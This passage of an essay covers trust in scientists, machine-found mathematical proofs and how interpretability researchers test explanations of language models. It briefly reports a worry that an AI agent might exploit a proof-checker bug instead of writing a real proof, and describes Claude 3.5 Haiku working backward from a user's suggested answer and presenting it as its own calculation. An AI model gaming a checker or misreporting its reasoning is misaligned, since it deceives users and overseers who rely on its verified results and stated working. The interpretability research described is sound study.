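Clark would therefore also ask about the group itself, including who pays for its work, how openly it makes decisions, whether one powerful member can overrule everyone else, and whether it rewards careful work. These questions would have helped an outsider assess OPERA's claim about faster-than-light neutrinos. The physicists were well qualified and honest, so judging them one by one would have suggested that the result was sound. But an outsider had good reason to wait, both because the group had asked others to look for a mistake and because several members had left their names off the first paper.

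How much weight to give a group relative to its members depends on the case. A small new team led by one influential scientist has no record as a group, so the leader's record matters a great deal. For a well-established body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its procedures matter more than any one author.

Clark admits that laypeople could seldom find all this information. One suggestion is to train professional assessors, who would have the time and skills to investigate research groups properly and publish their findings. The public would then have to decide whether to trust the assessors, but people might find it easier to judge a few assessors with long public records than thousands of research groups.

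### How much people trust scientists

Anderson distinguishes being able to judge experts well from being inclined to do so. People who have the ability may not use it if their news sources are irresponsible, if they mix mainly with others who share their politics, or if they distrust experts whose findings threaten their values. Surveys can show whom people trust, but not whether that trust is deserved.

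The largest recent survey found that most people trust scientists. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. National averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, so all were above the midpoint of 3.

About 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. These questions roughly match Anderson's concerns with expertise, honesty and responsiveness. A campaign that emphasizes scientists' expertise would therefore address the quality that the fewest people doubt.

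Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 American adults in October 2025, mostly online, and found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as a year earlier. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that Pew's figure fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023, so confidence has recovered only partly. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, reported in Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026), 68% at least somewhat agreed that they trusted science and scientists, and 14% disagreed. Verasight's lower figure doesn't show a decline since Pew's survey, because Verasight asked a different question and offered a neutral answer, which 19% chose.

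Politics makes a large difference to trust in scientists. Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats but only 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Both groups were judging the same scientists, so differences in competence or honesty can't explain the gap. People with different values may reasonably disagree about whether scientists serve the public interest, but they may also just be following their party.

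People should trust an agency less if its advice gets worse, but if it doesn't, they lose by ignoring it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports a survey of 1,650 American adults in February 2026. About two-thirds were confident that career scientists at federal health agencies gave trustworthy information, but only about four in ten said the same of the country's top health officials. Confidence in the CDC and two other agencies had dropped from about 75% in 2024 to about 61%. The survey can't show whether the agencies' advice got worse, but it does show that many people distinguish between the scientists in an agency and the politicians who oversee it.

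### Telling people that scientists agree

People often don't know how much experts agree. In recent surveys, the average person in Britain thought about 65% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change, and in Ireland about 71%. The true figure is at least 97%. Correcting this mistake might let people benefit from a consensus without judging individual experts.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read that message and also that 88% of climate scientists agree that it is a crisis. A control group read neither message. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

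The 97% message raised estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, which would place the average reader above 52% to 54% of the control group. The effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish clearly from zero, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists see climate change as a crisis made no further difference.

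Većkalov and colleagues found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected misperceptions more among people with low trust in climate scientists and right-leaning views, who tended to start with lower estimates of the consensus and so had more to correct. Some psychologists had expected such messages to fail with people who distrust climate scientists, or even to push them further away.

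The samples were not representative of the 27 countries. Participants were online volunteers, 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in cities. Lebanon supplied nine people and Germany 634. The large effect on estimates of scientific agreement is still credible, because it is close to the average in earlier studies, most of them American. But a person can accept the 97% figure and still disagree with the scientists, for example because they suspect groupthink.

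Consensus messages also don't make people better at telling a real consensus from a false one. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. As its title indicates, people's beliefs shifted with the agreement they perceived. If so, a false report of disagreement can also change what people believe, which is why it was worth paying for tobacco companies to promote doubt.

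### Feeling that one understands

People defer only if they realise they are laypeople, and they tend to overrate their understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people, many of them students at Yale University, to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After trying to explain step by step how some of these devices work, most participants rated their understanding lower than before.

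Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, when they asked people about capital cities, the plots of films or how to do tasks such as baking cookies. People can easily test whether they know the capital of Brazil, but they seldom have to explain how a lock works. They can also see and use the parts of a device, and may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

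People can feel that they understand something better because they believe scientists understand it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows by itself. They told some participants that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group received an explanation, but participants who were told that scientists had one rated their own understanding higher.

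This did not happen when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to count knowledge as partly their own if they could get access to it, just as someone might claim to know a phone number stored in their phone. The mistake is more serious with an explanation in a physics journal, which, unlike a stored number, is no use to a reader who can't follow it. Someone who hears that physicists understand the Higgs boson may therefore feel they understand it a little too, without being able to answer any questions about it.

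Rabb, Han and Sloman found the same effect for public policies in *How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (2021), which reports five experiments with 1,767 people. Participants felt they understood a policy better when they heard that others understood it, whatever their political party.

It is less clear whether exposing the illusion changes people's opinions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme positions on policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments with about 1,050 people in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021). As in the original study, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding, which suggests that the illusion is real, but their positions did not become more moderate.

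Overconfidence is particularly common among people who strongly reject a scientific consensus. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans about seven subjects, including vaccines, genetically modified food, nuclear power and evolution. Participants rated their understanding and took a test of scientific facts. On average, the people most opposed to the consensus rated their understanding highest and scored lowest on the test. In another study in the paper, participants could bet on scoring above average, and people more opposed to the consensus tended to earn less.

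The pattern was weaker for politically divisive subjects such as climate change, where party loyalty may matter more than how much people think they know. The studies also can't show what causes the pattern. People who feel well informed may see less reason to defer to experts, or people who already oppose the experts may claim more knowledge to justify their opposition. The main test covered general science, so someone could do badly on it and still know a good deal about vaccines.

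People can accept a consensus without understanding the subject. Many people who believe that humans are warming the planet couldn't explain how carbon dioxide traps heat. If they believe it because they trust climate scientists, their trust is well placed, but they know only that the claim is true, even if they feel that they understand why.

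## When machines supply results that people can check but do not understand

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. People had been trying to prove it since 1852. Part of the proof consisted of more than 1,000 hours of computer calculation, so nobody could check all of it by hand, and those who accepted the theorem had little idea why it was true. This put other mathematicians in much the same position as a member of the public who trusts climate scientists.

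### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that if it contained any of these arrangements, it could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. The original map would then not be the smallest, which is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

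The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the four-colour proof, as mathematicians had always been able to do with earlier proofs. To survey a proof is to work through it from beginning to end and be convinced. People who accepted the four-colour proof were relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as a physicist relies on an instrument. He concluded that mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof".

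No one has surveyed the whole four-colour proof or the whole classification of the finite simple groups, but people have worked through each part of the classification. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he and Benjamin Werner had checked the entire proof with Coq, a program that verifies every logical step. The check removed most of the remaining doubt but gave no simpler reason why four colours are enough.

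William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that people had argued about the four-colour proof more because they wanted to understand it than because they doubted it. He thought mathematicians should judge their work by how much it helps people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to help.

Thurston had learned this partly from experience. In the 1970s he rapidly proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, although he thought it still had plenty of good questions. He proved the results in his papers but didn't explain how he thought about them. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his methods, and many people joined him.

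### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can now check proofs in almost any subject with Lean, the language that Axiom used for the classification. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, statement and proof as code. Either way, the same small program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and a few standard axioms.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A line of Lean can look like this theorem and be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempt to prove that line, but a mistake that made a statement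 too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel could accept the proof.

An expert can spot the zero in seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The statement of the classification needs about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem, presumably because a list with a wrong group in it would be very hard to prove complete.

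People can also assume too much when a paper comes with Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a well-coordinated effort to translate mathematics into Lean, but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage.

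The kernel may contain mistakes too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, as AI systems became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had never seen one do this without being asked to. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) describes a newer checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent and can't rule out faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program.

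Checking a proof in Lean sometimes helps people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help with one of his proofs, which he still slightly doubted. Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Scholze later wrote that the project had taught him what made his argument work. But he had designed the argument himself and worked closely with the people who translated it into Lean.

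### A counterexample that fits on one line

One AI result of 2026, on the Jacobian conjecture, hardly needed a proof checker. The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. Such a map can be reversed near a given point if it never sends two different points there to the same place. The conjecture was that if a map can be reversed near every point, the whole map can be reversed.

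On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three dimensions with complex numbers as coordinates. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle. According to them, Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Claude Fable, an AI system, with helping to find the map.

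The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. For instance, the third coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

It takes only a slightly longer calculation to confirm that the map is reversible near every point.

It was harder to see why such a map should exist. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed this the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He wrote that the map looks like a "massive miracle" when presented as a bare formula, because up to 1,329 terms have to cancel out, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A geometric explanation had already appeared, and Tao rewrote it in more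 elementary terms.

The explanation starts with multiplication. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic, but a cubic can usually be split into such a pair in more than one way. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is x − 1 times one quadratic, x − 2 times another, and x − 3 times a third. Three different pairs give the same cubic, just as three points land in the same place.

Suppose someone knows which pair the cubic came from, for example the one with x − 1. If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots stay close to 1, 2 and 3, so the root near 1 must still belong to the linear expression. One can therefore reverse the multiplication near any given pair, but not overall.

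Tao still had to show that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He could verify this by calculation, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Within a day, mathematicians could explain most of a result that had looked like a coincidence, and they knew which step they could not explain. They still don't know whether the conjecture is true in two dimensions.

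### From waves to prime numbers

Larger results followed. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem about the equations for how fluids move, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that it had a Lean version of the proof the day after the models found it, and it published both together.

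On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables there is a quick way to calculate the determinant, and the theorem implies that there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent. As with local smoothing, other mathematicians received the computer-checkable version along with the argument, so they had no chance to study the argument first.

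Three days earlier, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to find. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula estimates about 78,628. As the upper limit increases, the error would never grow much faster than the square root of that limit.

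Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which is in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. One independent checker took under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

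Understanding it took much longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that month, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had explained the missing paper by saying that it would run to more than 250,000 pages, but then admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the proof needlessly long. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

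Mathematicians soon began to work out what the proof contained. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about sums over powers of primes. The guide then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A reader could therefore follow the last part of the argument but not see why the central inequality holds.

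On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the same proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. Every checker Rubinstein ran accepted it. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

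Other AI proofs have been easier to explain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had explained the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. How soon people understand a machine proof may depend on its length, whether anyone writes a readable version, and how much of it uses familiar ideas.

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page manuscript on the same problem by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, reports that the plan had been to spend another year improving the manuscript and showing it to experts. Masullo starts from a formula that earlier mathematicians had proved for finitely many primes and tries to extend it to all of them.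 He could explain this strategy, but 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来罕见一幕* (2026) reported on 22 November that other people were still checking whether it worked and trying to translate the manuscript into Lean.

### Verified and understood

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists keep these two achievements apart. A verified result is one whose correctness somebody has checked by accepted methods, such as replication or a proof checker. An understood result is a verified result that people in the field can also explain, defend and challenge. They must also keep the skills to do so without depending on one particular AI system. Applied to the mathematics above, the distinction gives these descriptions:

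| Argument | Verified? | What people could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Yes | The strategy, but not the computer's cases one by one |
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Nearly everything, after a day |
| Riemann hypothesis, Lean proof | Yes | Part of the strategy, in late November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis, Masullo's manuscript | Not by 22 November 2026 | The strategy its author intended |

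If Masullo's manuscript contains a serious mistake, being able to explain the manuscript does not mean understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true. So even a result that people understand has to be verified.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest four rules for results that AI systems find:

- A paper that reports such a result should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands should say so.
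- Funders and universities should pay for and reward the work of explaining verified results.
- That work should start with results that many others depend on, or whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse.

They trust labels on results more than rules about how researchers use AI, because nobody can see whether a mathematician asked a chatbot first, but colleagues can catch a false claim of understanding by asking questions. The labelling rule is sensible but rather crude. Tao could explain most of the Jacobian counterexample, and a plain "yes" on the label would have hidden the step he could not explain. Listing the unexplained steps would be more useful to anyone looking for a problem to work on.

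The Riemann hypothesis shows how the rule about dependence would work. Many published theorems depend on some form of it being true. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose answers were guaranteed only if a more general version of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers such a version, so a programmer can now rely on the guarantee without knowing why it holds. But a mathematician who hopes to prove something similar about other functions needs to know how the proof works, and would learn from the label that nobody can fully explain it yet.

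Tao has also argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion. In a 2026 lecture quoted by McBurnett, he said that digestion includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Leiden Declaration on artificial intelligence and mathematics (2026), which has 16 authors, likewise bases its norms for AI on the value of understanding, according to Heidari and Mohseni. Bartosz Naskręcki, who co-wrote the declaration, built a website that records who has checked what in the Riemann proof and includes a guide to how the argument proceeds.

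De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that the Lean code is a proof. They think a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. They observe that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which readers repair using what they already understand.

Mathematicians want proofs they can understand, but that is a poor reason not to call the Riemann result a proof. Several independent programs have checked every step of it, which is not true of most published papers. If a proof had to be understood to count as one, the same code could become a proof later, once somebody had explained it. It is clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and that people don't yet fully understand why it is true.

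### Can a machine be a link in the chain?

Ortmann argues in *Of opaque oracles* (2025) that depending on AI raises no new problem for the philosophy of science, because scientists have always relied on colleagues and instruments whose workings they can't follow. They need to establish that an AI system is reliable, just as they did for the bubble chamber.

Koskinen requires that scientists be able to take responsibility for their part of a result, which counts against this view. A machine can't take responsibility, and if its workings are opaque, its users may be unable to vouch for its part either. Heidari and Mohseni add that nobody can sanction an AI system the way a community sanctions its members, and that it has no reputation to lose.

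The Riemann proof supports Ortmann on whether the result is true. Nobody had to trust Claude, or even Alpöge, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty step from anyone. McBurnett, who is not a specialist, downloaded and checked all the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released, and says he understood none of them. No layperson could check the evidence for the Higgs boson this way. With Lean proofs, people outside the field can sometimes check a result themselves instead of choosing between experts. They still need experts to tell them what the formal statement means, and some proofs take a very large computer to check. When Anthropic sent Buzzard a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory.

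This part of the work also meets Koskinen's condition, because people took responsibility for it. Experts vouched for the formal statement, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published their results under their own names.

Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, a version of the system that had helped to find the proof, and Claude had written con-leche under a programmer's supervision. The same fault could have affected both the proof and its verification, much as OPERA's second neutrino run repeated the first run's error because both used the same clock. The risk seems very small, because many people repeated the checks with programs that Claude had not written, including Lean's official kernel.

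It is harder to find someone who can explain why the argument works. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A colleague, Nick Katz, checked the manuscript and kept asking about points he couldn't follow, one of which turned out to be a serious gap. Because Wiles understood the rest of the argument, he was able to repair the gap with Richard Taylor the following year. The Lean proof has no such gap, but in November 2026 nobody could explain why its central inequality had to hold. Alpöge wrote of the missing paper, "I can't produce anything readable anyway".

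Mathematicians can ask Claude for an explanation instead, and Rubinstein's guide shows that AI systems can help. But no kernel can check an explanation in ordinary language. A plausible but mistaken account of why a correct proof works could mislead readers, and probably only people who understand the mathematics would notice.

Ortmann is therefore right about machine results that people can check independently and completely, but Koskinen's worry is stronger for results they can't check this way. When AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein that nobody has examined, a biologist can point to its past accuracy, but no program can verify the prediction step by step.

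### Illusions of understanding

People may also fail to notice that they don't understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions that researchers who rely on AI may have. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with locks and zips. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its data and its makers.

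Messeri and Crockett argued from earlier research and did not run an experiment on scientists. Some later studies fit their warning. Hao and colleagues analyzed more than 41 million papers and reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI-supported research covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. The narrower range fits the concern about exploration, but it doesn't show that the scientists were under any illusion. Much of the AI-supported research also used older kinds of AI than the systems that now write proofs.

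Two experiments come closer to testing understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a later quiz, and the others averaged 67%. Heidari and Mohseni note that the assistant saved no significant time. Programmers who asked it to explain ideas tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

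*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it. They didn't think they had learned any less. This is the most direct evidence of an illusion of learning, although the participants were students and not scientists. A chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help largely removed the harm, so the effect depends partly on how people use the tool.

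The mathematicians who studied the results of 2026 were unusually frank about what they did not understand. Tao identified the step he could not explain geometrically, Rubinstein listed what his guide had not proved, and Buzzard said that nobody knew why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Tao also said he had discussed the Jacobian problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm calculations, so relying on AI did not stop him from noticing the gap. But these were experts writing in public about startling new results, when people were asking what the proofs meant. Such gaps may be harder to keep in mind once people have used a result for years and students learn it from a textbook.

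## How to test an explanation of an AI system

A proof checker can certify every step of the Riemann proof, but there is no such program for explanations of how Claude, the AI system that helped find the proof, arrives at its answers. Claude is a neural network, a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program changes the weights little by little until the network gives better answers. The developers have a record of every weight and can repeat any calculation exactly, but they usually can't say why those weights lead to one answer rather than another.

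A neural network consists of mathematics and code, so a complete description of it already exists, whereas a physicist's equations may fail to match the particles they describe. Even so, researchers usually have to run a network to find out what it will do. Timothy Nguyen (2026) concludes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the difficulty of making sense of these networks is what limits prediction.

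Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation. If a short account of why a network gave an answer is an explanation, so is a version with a million more steps, even if nobody can understand it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people can understand better. The new explanation may cover only part of the network or only one input, and it may be approximate.

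A usable explanation of a large network will nearly always be partial and approximate, so someone has to check that it keeps what matters. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. An explanation passes if people who each follow a part of it can use that part to say correctly what the network will do and what would change it, even if no one person follows the whole.

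### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. In one of the field's best-known examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The model might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or training might have linked Dallas directly to Austin because the two names often appear together.

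The network's basic units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second model to imitate part of Haiku's calculation using 30 million new units, called features, of which only a few hundred are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For example, some responded to Texas, and others raised the chance that the next word would be "Austin".

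They then drew a graph of how the active features affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, define the influence of one feature on another as

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

and a feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature contributes 3, the total is 5, and two-fifths of it comes from Texas. The sums are this simple only because the researchers hold some parts of the calculation fixed, including attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another.

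In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

But the graph described the imitation, which might work differently from Haiku. To check, the researchers changed the activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with those that were active when the question mentioned Oakland, which is in California. The question still mentioned Dallas, but Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

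A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not explain that answer. The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, though the intervention sometimes had to be stronger.

### How often this works, and what followed

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even those explanations cover a small fraction of what happens in the model. The Dallas example shows only that researchers can sometimes explain an answer.

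According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings. A group called OpenMOSS has redrawn the Dallas graph for a small open model, with attention included. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling and was also tried on questions about state capitals.

Newer tools read a model's internal activity without drawing a full graph. In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each stage of the calculation, the lens estimates which words the current activity would tend to make the model produce, now or later, using an average over 1,000 texts. It produces a short list of words, some of which appear in neither the question nor the answer. The basic version can find only concepts that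 are a single unit in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a refinement that picks up intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

Two leading teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Both teams still seek explanations, but they now put less weight on explaining a network completely and more on whether a partial explanation is useful.

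### Predicting new cases

An explanation may fit the answers researchers have already seen only because they built it to fit them. The Dallas graph is an extreme case. Wherever the imitation differs from Haiku on a prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the two match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

Without the corrections, the imitation can fail, so its success is stronger evidence. Ameisen and colleagues ran an imitation of a small 18-layer model on a varied set of texts, leaving out those where the next word was too easy to predict. The imitation's most likely next word matched the model's in 50% of cases, far better than chance, since a model chooses among many thousands of possible words.

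Labels can be tested in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested features active during addition on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had concluded from sample texts alone that one feature meant a sum ends in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Under the first label, the feature would be active for 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, but under the correct one it would be active for only 200. Nobody can list every case for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, so similar mistakes would be much harder to notice.

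A more demanding test is to predict what a model will do when the question changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. If so, a different suggested answer should lead to a different "cosine". The researchers varied the suggestion, and the model's working consistently ended at the answer they had suggested. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could work out, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

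### Changing the named part

The Texas swap is an example of the most common test in the field, which is to change the part an explanation names and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Ameisen and colleagues applied this test to many pairs of features. They ranked the pairs by how strongly one feature influenced the other in the graph, then suppressed the first feature in each pair and measured the effect on the second. The ranking from the graph and the ranking by measured effect had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The graphs are therefore a good but inexact guide to which features influence which. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after the change but became much worse over many layers, as small errors accumulated.

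A successful intervention shows that a part can affect the behaviour, but not that it is the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup because its training had rewarded chocolate in recipes. Suppressing one group of features changed the answer to "vegetables". Yet according to the graph, most of the influence towards chocolate came through routes that bypassed those features.

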